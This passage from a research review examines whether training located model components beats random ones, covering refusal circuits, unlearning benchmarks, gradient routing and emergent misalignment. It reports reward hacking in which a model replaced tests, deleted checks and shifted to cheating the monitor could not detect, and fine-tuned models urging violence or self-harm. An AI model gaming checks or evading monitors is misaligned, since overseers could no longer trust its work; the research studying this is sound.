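Other researchers had reported that located components do much better than random ones, especially in unlearning, where the aim is to make a model lose some knowledge or skill. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the same comparison on two unlearning tasks. One was to forget the answers to WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The other was to forget induction, the habit of continuing a pattern seen earlier in the text, as in completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". Forgetting is the percentage of wrong answers on the task, and retained accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on OpenBookQA:

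| Task to forget | Components trained | Forgetting (%) | Retained accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 68.5 | 46.7 |
| Biology | Random | 71.6 | 44.1 |
| Biology | Located | 73.6 | 45.7 |
| Induction | All | 87.3 | 32.4 |
| Induction | Random | 95.2 | 35.9 |
| Induction | Located | 95.5 | 36.7 |

On the induction task, training located components beat full training by 8.2 points, and training random components beat it by 7.9. On the biology task, the gains were 5.1 and 3.1 points respectively. Choosing located components over random ones therefore added 0.3 points on induction and 2.0 on biology. The experiments used five random seeds, but the paper gives no spread for these figures, so even the 2.0-point difference could be chance.

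The biology scores are also close to chance. A model that guesses among four options gets 75 per cent of the questions wrong, and the model got 73.6 per cent wrong after its located components were trained. The retained scores don't clearly favour restricted training either, since full training kept the most accuracy when the model had to forget biology.

### Do the responsible components move?

The explanation in *Navigating by Old Maps* is that training changes which components are responsible for a task. A mask chosen before training would then freeze some components that the model will need. Chen, Zhu and Wang made the same argument in favour of trial runs. This should be less of a problem for facts than for skills, because facts depend more on MLP matrices, which seem to keep their roles longer than attention matrices do.

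Chen and colleagues measured how far a circuit moved by locating it again at many points during full fine-tuning and adding up the changes in the effects of all its connections. On their scale, the distance for induction was 1.65 in the attention matrices and 0.84 in the MLP matrices. For FEVER, a collection of factual statements, the distances were 1.15 and 0.46. Circuits moved even when the researchers trained the model only on examples it already answered correctly.

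They tested the explanation by fine-tuning the whole model, locating the circuit in the fine-tuned version, and then training only that circuit's components in a new run. With arithmetic as the target task, this clearly improved results on both arithmetic and the science questions. NeFT's trial run relies on the same idea. The result supports the explanation, but it comes from a single task, and the method needs a complete fine-tuning run before the targeted one.

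Chen and colleagues suggest that gradients could predict the later circuit with less computation, because they indicate what training is about to change. The evidence for this is mixed. On a task of choosing the right pronoun for a name, a gradient-based search led to 91 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 and 88 per cent for two other searches. On arithmetic, the gradient-based search led to 73 per cent, compared with 74 and 71 per cent for the other two.

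Some of the apparent movement may be measurement error. To check stability, they located circuits separately from two random fifths of the data and compared the rankings of the connections. After fine-tuning on arithmetic, the rankings correlated at only 0.45 for attention and 0.66 for MLP matrices, compared with 0.88 and 0.95 for FEVER. They take a low correlation as a sign that the model hasn't finished learning the task. But if two samples of the same data give such different attention circuits, circuits from different stages of training would differ even if nothing had moved. A useful baseline would be the distance between two circuits located in the same weights from different samples.

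A search could also find different circuits because several circuits can do the same job, as *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found for refusal.

### Finding a refusal circuit

Yu and colleagues wanted to make models refuse harmful requests without making them less useful. Language models refuse some harmful requests even before safety training, and the researchers planned to find the part responsible and apply safety training only to that part. They used Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B.

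Their unit is one row of an MLP block's gate, up or down projection. They call every row a neuron, although a gate or up row contains only some of the incoming weights of a hidden neuron, and a down row contains the weights that write to one residual coordinate. The search gives each row a mask value and leaves the model's weights as they are. It minimises

L = L_refuse(circuit) + L_comply(rest) + λ × (sum over matrices of the share of rows kept)

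The first term is low if the model refuses harmful requests when only the circuit's rows are active in the MLP blocks, and the second is low if the model obeys them when only the other rows are active. The third keeps the circuit small. Using 100 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a compliant answer, they found circuits containing less than 1 per cent of the rows.

Each model refused all 50 harmful prompts from a different collection when only the circuit was active, and none when only the other rows were active. The search had optimised the mask for exactly these two results, so they are weaker evidence of sufficiency and necessity than they appear. The test also included no harmless prompts, so a damaged model that refuses everything would pass it.

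Zeroing the circuit raised the rate of harmful answers more than zeroing equally many random rows in all three models. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Llama's rate rose from 48 to 91 per cent without the circuit, but only to 49 without the random rows. Mistral's rose from 42 to 88 per cent without the circuit and fell to 35 without the random rows. Qwen was more fragile, and its rate rose from 33 to 89 per cent without the circuit and to 64 without the random rows.

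The circuit is not unique, however. Yu and colleagues repeated the search independently on the same model and found an average overlap of 0.26 between circuits (the number of rows in both circuits divided by the number in either). Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 41 per cent of their rows. This is far above chance, but a mask built from one circuit would still freeze most of the rows in the other, even though both circuits can produce refusals.

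### Training the refusal circuit

For the safety training, they used LoRA and applied the mask to its update:

W' = W + M B A

B and A are the small matrices that LoRA trains, and M sets the change to zero in every row outside the circuit. The random control apparently has as many rows in each matrix as the circuit does, so it matches the circuit's spread over the layers, unlike the random heads in the Llama 2 experiments. A third version applied LoRA to the whole network, including the attention heads.

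They trained each version either on examples of refusals (supervised fine-tuning, SFT) or on pairs of a safe and a harmful answer (direct preference optimisation, DPO). The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests that a model answered harmfully and the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that it refused. These XSTest requests only sound dangerous.

| Model and training | Harmful: before | Harmful: full LoRA | Harmful: random | Harmful: circuit | Refused: before | Refused: full LoRA | Refused: random | Refused: circuit |
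|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 50.3 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 5.7 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama, DPO | 50.3 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen, SFT | 34.0 | 0.6 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 28.4 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, DPO | 34.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 34.8 | 8.0 | 17.6 |
| Mistral, SFT | 39.6 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Mistral, DPO | 39.6 | 16.4 | 37.7 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

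Training the circuit reduced harmful answers more than training random rows did in five of the six comparisons, and both reduced them to zero in the sixth. The average rate of harmful answers across all six was 3.9 per cent with the circuit, 15.6 per cent with random rows and 8.6 per cent with full LoRA. This is the best evidence so far that choosing the right components can improve training.

Yu and colleagues also repeated the training with four random seeds. In Llama, an average of 5.5 per cent of answers were harmful after training the circuit, compared with 20.3 per cent after training random rows. The figures were 11.3 and 19.8 per cent in Qwen, and 5.4 and 12.6 per cent in Mistral. The reported confidence intervals for the differences are narrow, but they come from resampling the 159 prompts and so leave out much of the variation between training runs. Based on the spread across the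 four runs, the difference is more than four standard errors in Llama, about 2.6 in Qwen and just under two in Mistral.

The result is clearest for Llama, where the worst circuit run (8.8 per cent) was better than the best of 18 random runs (11.3 per cent). But for training the Llama circuit on refusals, the paper lists a larger batch size than for the other refusal runs and a checkpoint taken after progress had levelled off. If the random runs didn't use the same settings, the settings may account for part of the difference.

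Training the circuit's rows instead of random ones did not reduce side effects. On average, the models refused 16.2 per cent of the harmless requests after full LoRA, 6.7 per cent after training the circuit and 4.5 per cent after training random rows. Random rows did better than the circuit in four of the six comparisons. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 points after training either set of rows and 0.9 points after full LoRA.

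This comparison is slightly biased against the circuit, because a model that has learned less about refusing will also refuse fewer harmless requests. In the DPO run on Mistral, the version trained on random rows had hardly learned anything. A better test would train both versions until they gave equally few harmful answers and then compare the side effects. The DPO run on Qwen comes close to this test, because both versions stopped giving harmful answers on HarmBench. The version trained on the circuit refused 17.6 per cent of harmless requests, while the version trained on random rows refused only 8.0 per cent.

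SN-Tune, an earlier method that picks the attention and MLP neurons most active on harmful prompts, did worse than random selection. When Yu and colleagues trained such a set in Llama on refusals, the model gave no harmful answers on HarmBench but refused 86.4 per cent of the harmless requests, and its GSM8K score fell from 50.3 to 31.5. Since the set included attention weights, it is unclear how much of the damage came from choosing the wrong neurons.

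### Harmful requests that look harmless

The HarmBench prompts were new to the models, but most of them were openly harmful, like the training prompts. XSTest also has 200 harmful requests written to resemble its harmless ones, which are a harder test of generalisation. These are the percentages that the models answered harmfully:

| Model | Before | SFT, full LoRA | SFT, circuit | DPO, full LoRA | DPO, circuit |
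|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 64.5 | 50.5 | 62.0 | 53.0 | 48.5 |
| Qwen | 61.5 | 30.5 | 47.5 | 1.0 | 36.0 |
| Mistral | 66.0 | 40.0 | 51.0 | 26.5 | 21.5 |

In Llama, training the circuit on refusals cut harmful answers on HarmBench by almost 45 points but on these prompts by only 2.5. The effect evidently depended on how obviously harmful a request was. This could also explain the low rate of over-refusal, because a model that rarely refuses anything in XSTest will also refuse few of its harmless requests.

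Full LoRA transferred better when the models trained on refusals, although it also made them refuse more harmless requests. DPO on the circuit did better than DPO with full LoRA in Llama and Mistral. Yu and colleagues give no figures for random rows on this test, so we can't tell whether the choice of rows affects how well the training transfers.

### Changing the rule or the unit

If many sets of neurons work, replacing one selection rule with another should make little difference. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) tests this with a method that calculates weight changes directly instead of training. Models often refuse a harmful request in English but obey it in a language such as Bengali. The method adjusts the incoming weights of selected MLP neurons so that harmful requests in other languages produce activations more like those in English,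 and it penalises changes on harmless text.

The paper's own rule selects neurons whose activations differ most clearly between harmful and harmless requests. In Llama-3.2-1B, editing these neurons lowered the share of unsafe answers from 28.3 to 17.5 per cent. Editing neurons with large positive weights in a linear probe instead lowered it to 14.9 per cent. Accuracy on multilingual school mathematics fell from 18.6 per cent to 18.4 with the paper's rule and 17.7 with the probe.

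Liang and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend on a particular way of selecting neurons. But the two rules may have picked many of the same neurons, and the comparison doesn't include random ones. The example texts had a much larger effect than the rule. When the researchers used only one of their two sets of examples in the calculation, the share of unsafe answers rose to 68.6 per cent and the mathematics score fell to 0.1.

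Neurons may also be too large a unit to select. In work on MUDMAN, an unlearning method, selecting single weights worked better than selecting whole neurons. This makes sense if one neuron serves several purposes, because a mask over whole neurons trains either all of a neuron's weights or none. If neurons are too large a unit, a poor result for located neurons is not necessarily evidence against localisation in general.

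### How much the choice adds

Comparing full training with training random components shows the benefit of training less of the model. Training the located components instead of random ones then shows how much it helps to choose them well.

In the unlearning experiments by Chen and colleagues, training fewer components accounts for 61 per cent of the located components' advantage over full training for biology and 96 per cent for induction. In the refusal experiments, it accounts for all of the reduction in over-refusal, since training random rows reduced over-refusal more on average than training the circuit did. The reduction in harmful answers came from the choice of rows, since training the circuit lowered their average rate by 11.7 points compared with full LoRA, while training random rows raised it by 7.0.

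Training random components still produced much of the effect on the target behaviour. Random rows achieved 69 per cent of the circuit's average reduction in harmful answers relative to the untrained models, not far below the 81 per cent that random heads achieved against sycophancy in Llama 2. The share varied widely between runs, from 6 per cent in the DPO run on Mistral to 100 per cent in the DPO run on Qwen.

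Even without a mask, it may be possible to get the benefit of training less. Chen and colleagues apparently used one learning rate for all three versions, although the best rate depends on how many weights are trained. A lower rate might prevent the same damage in full training, but testing this would require tuning full training as carefully as the restricted versions.

Choosing neurons with a probe also may not bring the gain that came from choosing the refusal circuit. Yu and colleagues searched for rows that make the model refuse, so they selected directly for the behaviour they wanted to train, whereas O'Brien and colleagues only looked for coordinates that help to predict sycophancy.

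## Edits where the right location is known in advance

Training the components that researchers had located often did little better than training random ones. The researchers may have located the wrong components, or small edits may have limits even when the location is right. To separate these explanations, researchers can choose where a model will store some information, train it to store the information there, and then try to remove it.

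### Writing facts into chosen weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built two such models for testing unlearning methods. They continued training the open models OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B on ordinary text mixed with texts about 1,200 invented people, including their email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 per cent of the weights, excluding the embeddings, normalisation weights and last two layers. A gradient mask restricted updates from texts about a person to the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change every weight.

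The models learned many of the details this way, which fits Hase and colleagues' view that many parts of a model could hold a given fact. But with 1 or 2 per cent of the weights per group, neither model memorised enough to be useful, and even at 5 per cent both memorised less than models trained without a mask.

Three of the groups supply the facts to forget and the other three supply facts to keep, so the right location for an edit is 15 per cent of the weights that the masks could use. Boglioni and colleagues score each weight by how much an unlearning method changed it, or by how far the method reversed the change from the earlier training. They define the method's precision as the AUC of this score for telling weights in the right location from the rest, so 0.5 is chance. They try several scores for each method and report the most favourable.

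### Editing with the true mask

OracleGrad has access to the true mask and trains only the weights inside it. It minimises

L = α L_keep − γ L_forget

where the two losses are the usual ones on the facts to keep and the facts to forget, and α and γ set their relative weight. Boglioni and colleagues compared it with three methods that don't know the mask. SimNPO makes the unwanted answers less likely, with a push that weakens as the model forgets. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train. AlphaEdit changes the down projections of five early layers and removes the part of each change that would affect knowledge it is meant to preserve.

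These are averages over the four kinds of detail. "Tokens right" is the percentage of an answer's tokens that the model still predicts correctly. The last column is the change in score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in percentage points.

| Model and method | Precision | Forget: tokens right | Keep: tokens right | Keep: probability of answer (%) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 0.50 | 56.0 | 73.5 | 10.7 | −0.1 |
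| 1B, MemFlex | 0.50 | 9.6 | 98.4 | 14.8 | −1.4 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 0.52 | 6.8 | 93.2 | 85.6 | −2.0 |
| 1B, OracleGrad | 0.91 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −0.9 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 0.50 | 31.9 | 55.7 | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 0.50 | 3.0 | 100.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 0.51 | 4.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | −27.9 |
| 7B, OracleGrad | 0.91 | 3.2 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −0.6 |

With the true mask, even a simple loss removed nearly all the unwanted details, left the others intact and barely lowered the MMLU score. Local editing can therefore work very well. SimNPO removed nearly as much, but it lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 28 points. MemFlex matched OracleGrad on forgetting and MMLU in the 7B model, although its precision was no better than chance. It did worse on the facts to keep, where the model still ranked the right tokens first but the probability of the right answer fell to 8.6 per cent.

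The precision score puts methods that select whole neurons or modules at a disadvantage. The masks consist of single weights scattered at random, so every neuron contains about the same share of the weights that store the facts to forget. A neuron mask like the one O'Brien and colleagues used would score close to 0.5 whichever neurons it selected. Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads, and found that models memorised about as much with these as with the scattered masks, but did not use them in the main tests.

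To test whether the edits had removed the knowledge or only hidden it, they briefly trained the edited models on details about other people, which can bring back hidden facts. They counted how many of the 100 people whose details should have been forgotten had a detail leak at least once in 200 attempts. Email addresses leaked for many people after editing with AlphaEdit or MemFlex, for fewer with SimNPO, and for the fewest with OracleGrad. But for phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, and the 7B model edited with MemFlex leaked no phone numbers. High precision may therefore help to resist this attack, but it isn't necessary.

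These comparisons don't isolate the effect of location, because the methods also differ in their losses and in how many weights they train. The missing control is OracleGrad's own loss with a random mask of the same size. The test also favours OracleGrad, because the facts to keep were in weights that it couldn't change. It would be harder to forget some people in a group while keeping others whose details share the same weights.

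### Where to store and where to edit

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested location more directly in *Storage Is Not Strategy*. They wrote synthetic facts into models through known sets of parameters, then tried to remove each fact in different places. A score for locating stored facts identified the right parameters with an AUC of 0.981. But removing a fact where it was stored worked better for only 17 of 36 facts, which is about chance. Removing the fact with LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36.

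If there were only two places to choose from, these counts imply that about half the facts were stored in LoRA, and that training LoRA was nearly always the better way to remove a fact, wherever it was stored. LoRA may have worked better because it is easier to train, not because it acts in a better place. Even so, knowing almost perfectly where a fact was stored did very little to help the researchers choose which weights to train.

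Qian and colleagues instead choose weights by the predicted effect of the update. For a group of weights g, the score is

s(g) = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

F is the predicted gain in forgetting from a small step in those weights alone. R and P are the predicted damage to facts that should be kept and to other protected behaviour, and N is the effect on neutral examples. All four come from gradients, and ε prevents division by zero. A group with F = 0.6, R = 0.2, P = 0.1 and N = 0.1 scores about 4. A group with F = 0.9 and the same R and P scores only about 1 if its effect on neutral examples is much larger (N = 0.7).

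The best group depends on the loss as well as the fact. For two closely related unlearning losses, NPO and SimNPO, the sets selected using the score were equal in size but shared only about a quarter of their members. With these losses, the method did better on LACUNA than three other ways of selecting weights. Its groups were the output vectors of hidden neurons, which all contain about the same share of the true mask, so its advantage must come mainly from something other than finding the storage site. With the type of loss that OracleGrad uses, several other selection methods did better than this one.

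### Reserving weights before training

Boglioni and colleagues took the idea of a mask that depends on the example from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. The original version masks the gradients that flow back through activations. For an activation vector a and a mask m, the layer passes on

m ⊙ a + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The output is therefore always a, but an example can only train the weights behind the entries where its mask is 1.

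Restricting gradients during training can give a single residual coordinate a meaning, which coordinates ordinarily lack. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters from scratch and, wherever the next token was "California", let gradients through only one coordinate in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate were forms of "California", followed by other states and cities such as Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had restricted gradients only for "California". Increasing the coordinate's value made the model write about California.

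In a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 hidden neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. At first, the loss rose more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on text about hazardous biology (by 1.69). The researchers then trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary text, followed by a few steps on two biology examples to see how easily the knowledge would return. After this, the loss was 0.03 above its original level on ordinary text and 0.18 above it on biology text. The deletion did remove something specific, but this was visible only after the retraining.

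Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method so that the model also learns to work without the reserved weights. They call it selective gradient masking, and it has three rules:

| Training example | Forward pass | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic to remove | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as another topic | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
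| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. They tested this by training a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the topic to remove. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden neurons. For comparison, they trained models without the biology articles, and others that also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

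They express the results as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38 per cent means the model predicts a given kind of text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 38 per cent less computation.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out biology | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Leave out related subjects too | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

Selective masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the stricter filter did. Filtering improved general knowledge because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on other articles. After selective masking, fine-tuning on biology took 350 steps to restore performance to the level of an ordinary model, compared with 50 steps after RMU, a method that removes knowledge from an already trained model.

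But the model had never learned much biology. Its compute penalty on biology was already 85 per cent before the researchers deleted the reserved weights. In a version with looser masking and more reserved neurons, deletion raised the penalty from 30 to 88 per cent, which is better evidence that the knowledge was in the reserved weights.

The method's main advantage over filtering is in handling mislabelled data. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled, so it could change any weight. Filtering would have left all of this text in the training data. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. That percentage stayed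 between 0.5 and 2 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled.

Cloud and colleagues had suggested that this happens because labelled examples first build useful features in the reserved weights. These features would then help with unlabelled examples too, leaving less error for the other weights to learn from. They call this absorption, but it is unrelated to absorption between SAE features. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text did produce much larger gradients in the reserved weights, relative to their size, than in the other weights. Less information leaked in larger models, but the largest model in that comparison had only 64 million parameters.

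### Memory slots for new facts

One can also give a model many small stores and let each input use only a few, rather than reserving weights for a topic. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one MLP block of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, each with a learned key and value. For each token, each of four memory heads picks the 32 slots whose keys best match the token's vector and adds up their values, weighted by how well each key matches.

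To teach the model a new fact, they train only the slots that the fact uses unusually often. Slot i has the score

s(i) = c(i) / Σ_j c(j) × log( (|B| + 1) / (n_i + 1) )

where c(i) counts how often the current batch uses the slot, |B| is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample (1,000), and n_i is the number of those that use the slot. Search engines have long used this formula, called TF-IDF, to find the words that are characteristic of a document. A slot with 2 per cent of the batch's uses scores zero if every reference batch uses it too, because log(1001/1001) is 0. A slot with only 0.5 per cent scores 0.005 × log(1001/10), or 0.023, if just nine reference batches use it.

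Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, training the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step. They measured forgetting on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions. The model's score fell by 11 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for LoRA and 89 per cent for full fine-tuning, and it learned the new facts at least as well as with those methods.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of optimiser. The memory model used plain gradient descent and the other methods used AdamW, because each performed best that way. With plain gradient descent, one LoRA run lowered the Natural Questions score from about 0.14 to 0.09, but it learned fewer of the new facts. The memory model still forgot less than the others when all used AdamW.

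The selection method also matters, since choosing the same number of slots by raw use, without the comparison to ordinary text, taught the model about as much but made it forget more. Lin and colleagues didn't test random slots, which would probably have failed. The batch would never use most of a random 500, so training couldn't change them. In an ordinary MLP block, by contrast, many neurons are at least slightly active on any given token, which may be one reason random masks do so well there.

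*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such a memory to ordinary pretrained models. It reports little forgetting when the models are trained on new facts, whereas full fine-tuning learned less and badly damaged performance on school mathematics. But the new slots only store new information. What the model learned before is still in its old weights, and rules for selecting slots don't locate it there.

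### From facts to behaviour

None of these experiments concerns sycophancy, but two projects have tried gradient routing on behaviour. In one, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to walk to a diamond and not to a ghost. They could check which it had reached in only some episodes, and in those they trained one part of the network on diamonds and another on ghosts. With labels at 5 per cent of the squares, the diamond part alone did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels.

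*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return its answer with the code that tests it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that it uses each number only once, or swapping the puzzle for an easier one. An automatic monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

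Ward and colleagues added two sets of new neurons to every MLP block and froze the original model. When a monitor detected cheating, they updated only the first set. Otherwise they updated both. They also trained the second set alone on programming problems where cheating was impossible. At the end, they deleted the first set.

Before the deletion, the model cheated on up to 38 per cent of the puzzles by replacing the test. Afterwards it hardly cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model on a version of the task that didn't allow cheating. A control similar to the one LACUNA lacks used the same new neurons and the same deletion but no routing, and the model still cheated on about 22 per cent of the puzzles. The difference shows that the routing had concentrated the cheating in the deleted neurons. Penalising detected cheating worked worse than routing,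 because the model learned to delete the check on the numbers instead and did so on about 26 per cent of the puzzles.

So a behaviour can be local enough to remove, at least when researchers choose its location before the model learns it. A developer might be able to do the same for sycophancy by routing flattering answers to separate neurons during the training that would otherwise teach the model to flatter. But Gemma 2 was already sycophantic when O'Brien and colleagues began, and its original training had reserved no neurons for the behaviour.

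## Small updates with wide effects

A developer correcting a finished model has no reserved neurons to delete, and has to update a few weights and hope that the model's other behaviour doesn't change. But some small updates change how a model answers questions on almost any subject. The best-studied examples come from training a model to give bad advice.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. None of the examples mentioned the security holes. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then responded to prompts unrelated to programming by telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money, and arguing for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

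In the usual test, the fine-tuned model answers eight open-ended questions many times. Another model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates as about 20 per cent for GPT-4o and 4.7 per cent for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

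Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with a much smaller update, a single rank-one LoRA adapter on one MLP down projection. Such an adapter replaces the matrix W_down with

W_down + s b aᵀ

where a has one entry for each hidden neuron, b has one for each residual coordinate, and s is a fixed scale. If the hidden neurons have activations h, the adapter adds s(a · h) b to the layer's output. It always adds the same direction, and the input only determines how much of it. In Qwen2.5-14B, a and b together contain 18,944 numbers, while the whole model has more than 14 billion weights. Training only one hidden neuron's output vector would be a special case, in which a is zero everywhere except at that neuron.

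Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. They set s to 256, so the adapter's effect was much larger than one would expect from so few numbers. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply, as Turner's group had found.

Other reported properties of emergent misalignment were less robust. About 40 examples of safe advice at first seemed enough to realign the model and protect it against more bad advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, further bad advice misaligned the model again. They also found no sudden turn in the adapter's direction when misalignment began, although Turner's group had reported one.

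Drake and Eberstadt measured how the effect depends on the adapter's rank. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code, with adapters on all linear layers instead of only one, and sampled 800 answers at each rank. All figures are percentages:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose | Coherent answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 79 | 1.4 |
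| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 86 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 92 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 93 | 5.4 |

The smallest adapter caused the most misalignment and the greatest loss of coherence. Full fine-tuning on the same data left the misalignment rate at about 0.3 per cent, and the rate stayed near zero in repeated runs.

The breadth of the effect depends on the data and the model as well as on the size of the update. In the 7B and 14B versions of the model, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers at most about 2 per cent of the time at any rank. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32B model on bad medical advice, about 22 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 14 per cent for risky financial advice and 6 per cent for dangerous advice about extreme sports.

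### Why training finds the general solution

A model could fit the financial examples by giving bad advice only about money. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the efficiency and stability of this narrow solution and general misalignment, and found the general solution much easier to reach.

The rank-one adapter shows why this might happen. Suppose two hidden neurons have activations (3, 1) on questions about money and (3, 0) on all other questions. With a = (3, 1), the product a · h is 10 on questions about money and 9 on everything else, so the push towards bad advice is almost as strong on other questions. An adapter with a = (0, 10) also gives 10 on questions about money and gives zero elsewhere, but this vector is more than three times as long, so training has to move the weights further to reach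 it. Each gradient step on a question about money also pushes a along (3, 1), because the gradient is proportional to the activations. If all the training examples are about money, the loss does not penalise the effect on other questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could lead training to a narrow solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules, including some that repeatedly raise the rate, which can move a model from one solution to another. No run achieved clearly better alignment at an equal or lower training loss. This is only weak evidence that narrow solutions are hard to reach, because none of the schedules rewarded narrowness and, as Zhang and colleagues note, all the runs may have ended in the same solution.

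Drake and Eberstadt's results with insecure code show that training can find the narrow solution. They suggest that a large update can build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, while a low-rank update, such as LoRA's, has to use a direction for harmful behaviour that the model already contains. The weight changes partly support this. LoRA's changes were 3.7 times as concentrated along that direction as along a random one, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning.

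They also tested whether the size of the update, rather than its rank, explains the difference. They repeated full fine-tuning with a penalty on moving the weights far from their original values. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.1 to only 1.1 per cent at the strongest penalty, so a small total change doesn't seem to be enough to cause broad misalignment. But the strongest penalty also prevented the model from learning to write insecure code, so that run gives little evidence about how it would have learned the task.

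If rank matters, a gradient mask that leaves a few per cent of neurons trainable may be less risky than a rank-one adapter. The mask that O'Brien and colleagues used on Gemma 2 2B apparently leaves about 73 rows trainable in each selected down projection, so the change to each matrix can have a rank of up to 73. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, most of the misalignment had disappeared at rank 64. The models and data are too different for a direct comparison, but a mask that selects very few neurons might restrict the rank too much for the model to learn a narrow solution.

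The broad behaviour can also depend on a few components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical, financial and sports advice, using rank-32 adapters throughout the attention and MLP layers. On 168 prompts outside the training subject, 27 to 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned. For each copy, they then located the five attention heads that contributed most to a direction associated with misalignment, and replaced those heads' outputs with the original model's. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

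| Training data | No replacement | Five located heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

In each model, all ten random sets, which came from the same layers, did worse than the located heads. Three of the five located heads were the same in all three copies. The test used only nine prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, it shows that a behaviour can depend heavily on a few heads and appear on many subjects, so retraining a small located set won't necessarily have a narrow effect.

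All these experiments added harmful behaviour to models rather than removing it. Fine-tuning on good medical advice left about 1 per cent of answers misaligned, so narrow training on good examples shows no sign of making a model broadly harmful. But the calculation with two neurons applies whether the new behaviour is good or bad. If a model learns to resist users from loaded prompts alone, nothing in its training limits the resistance to those prompts. The correction may therefore extend to new kinds of sycophancy, or it may make the model contradict users who are right.

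### Changing one fact

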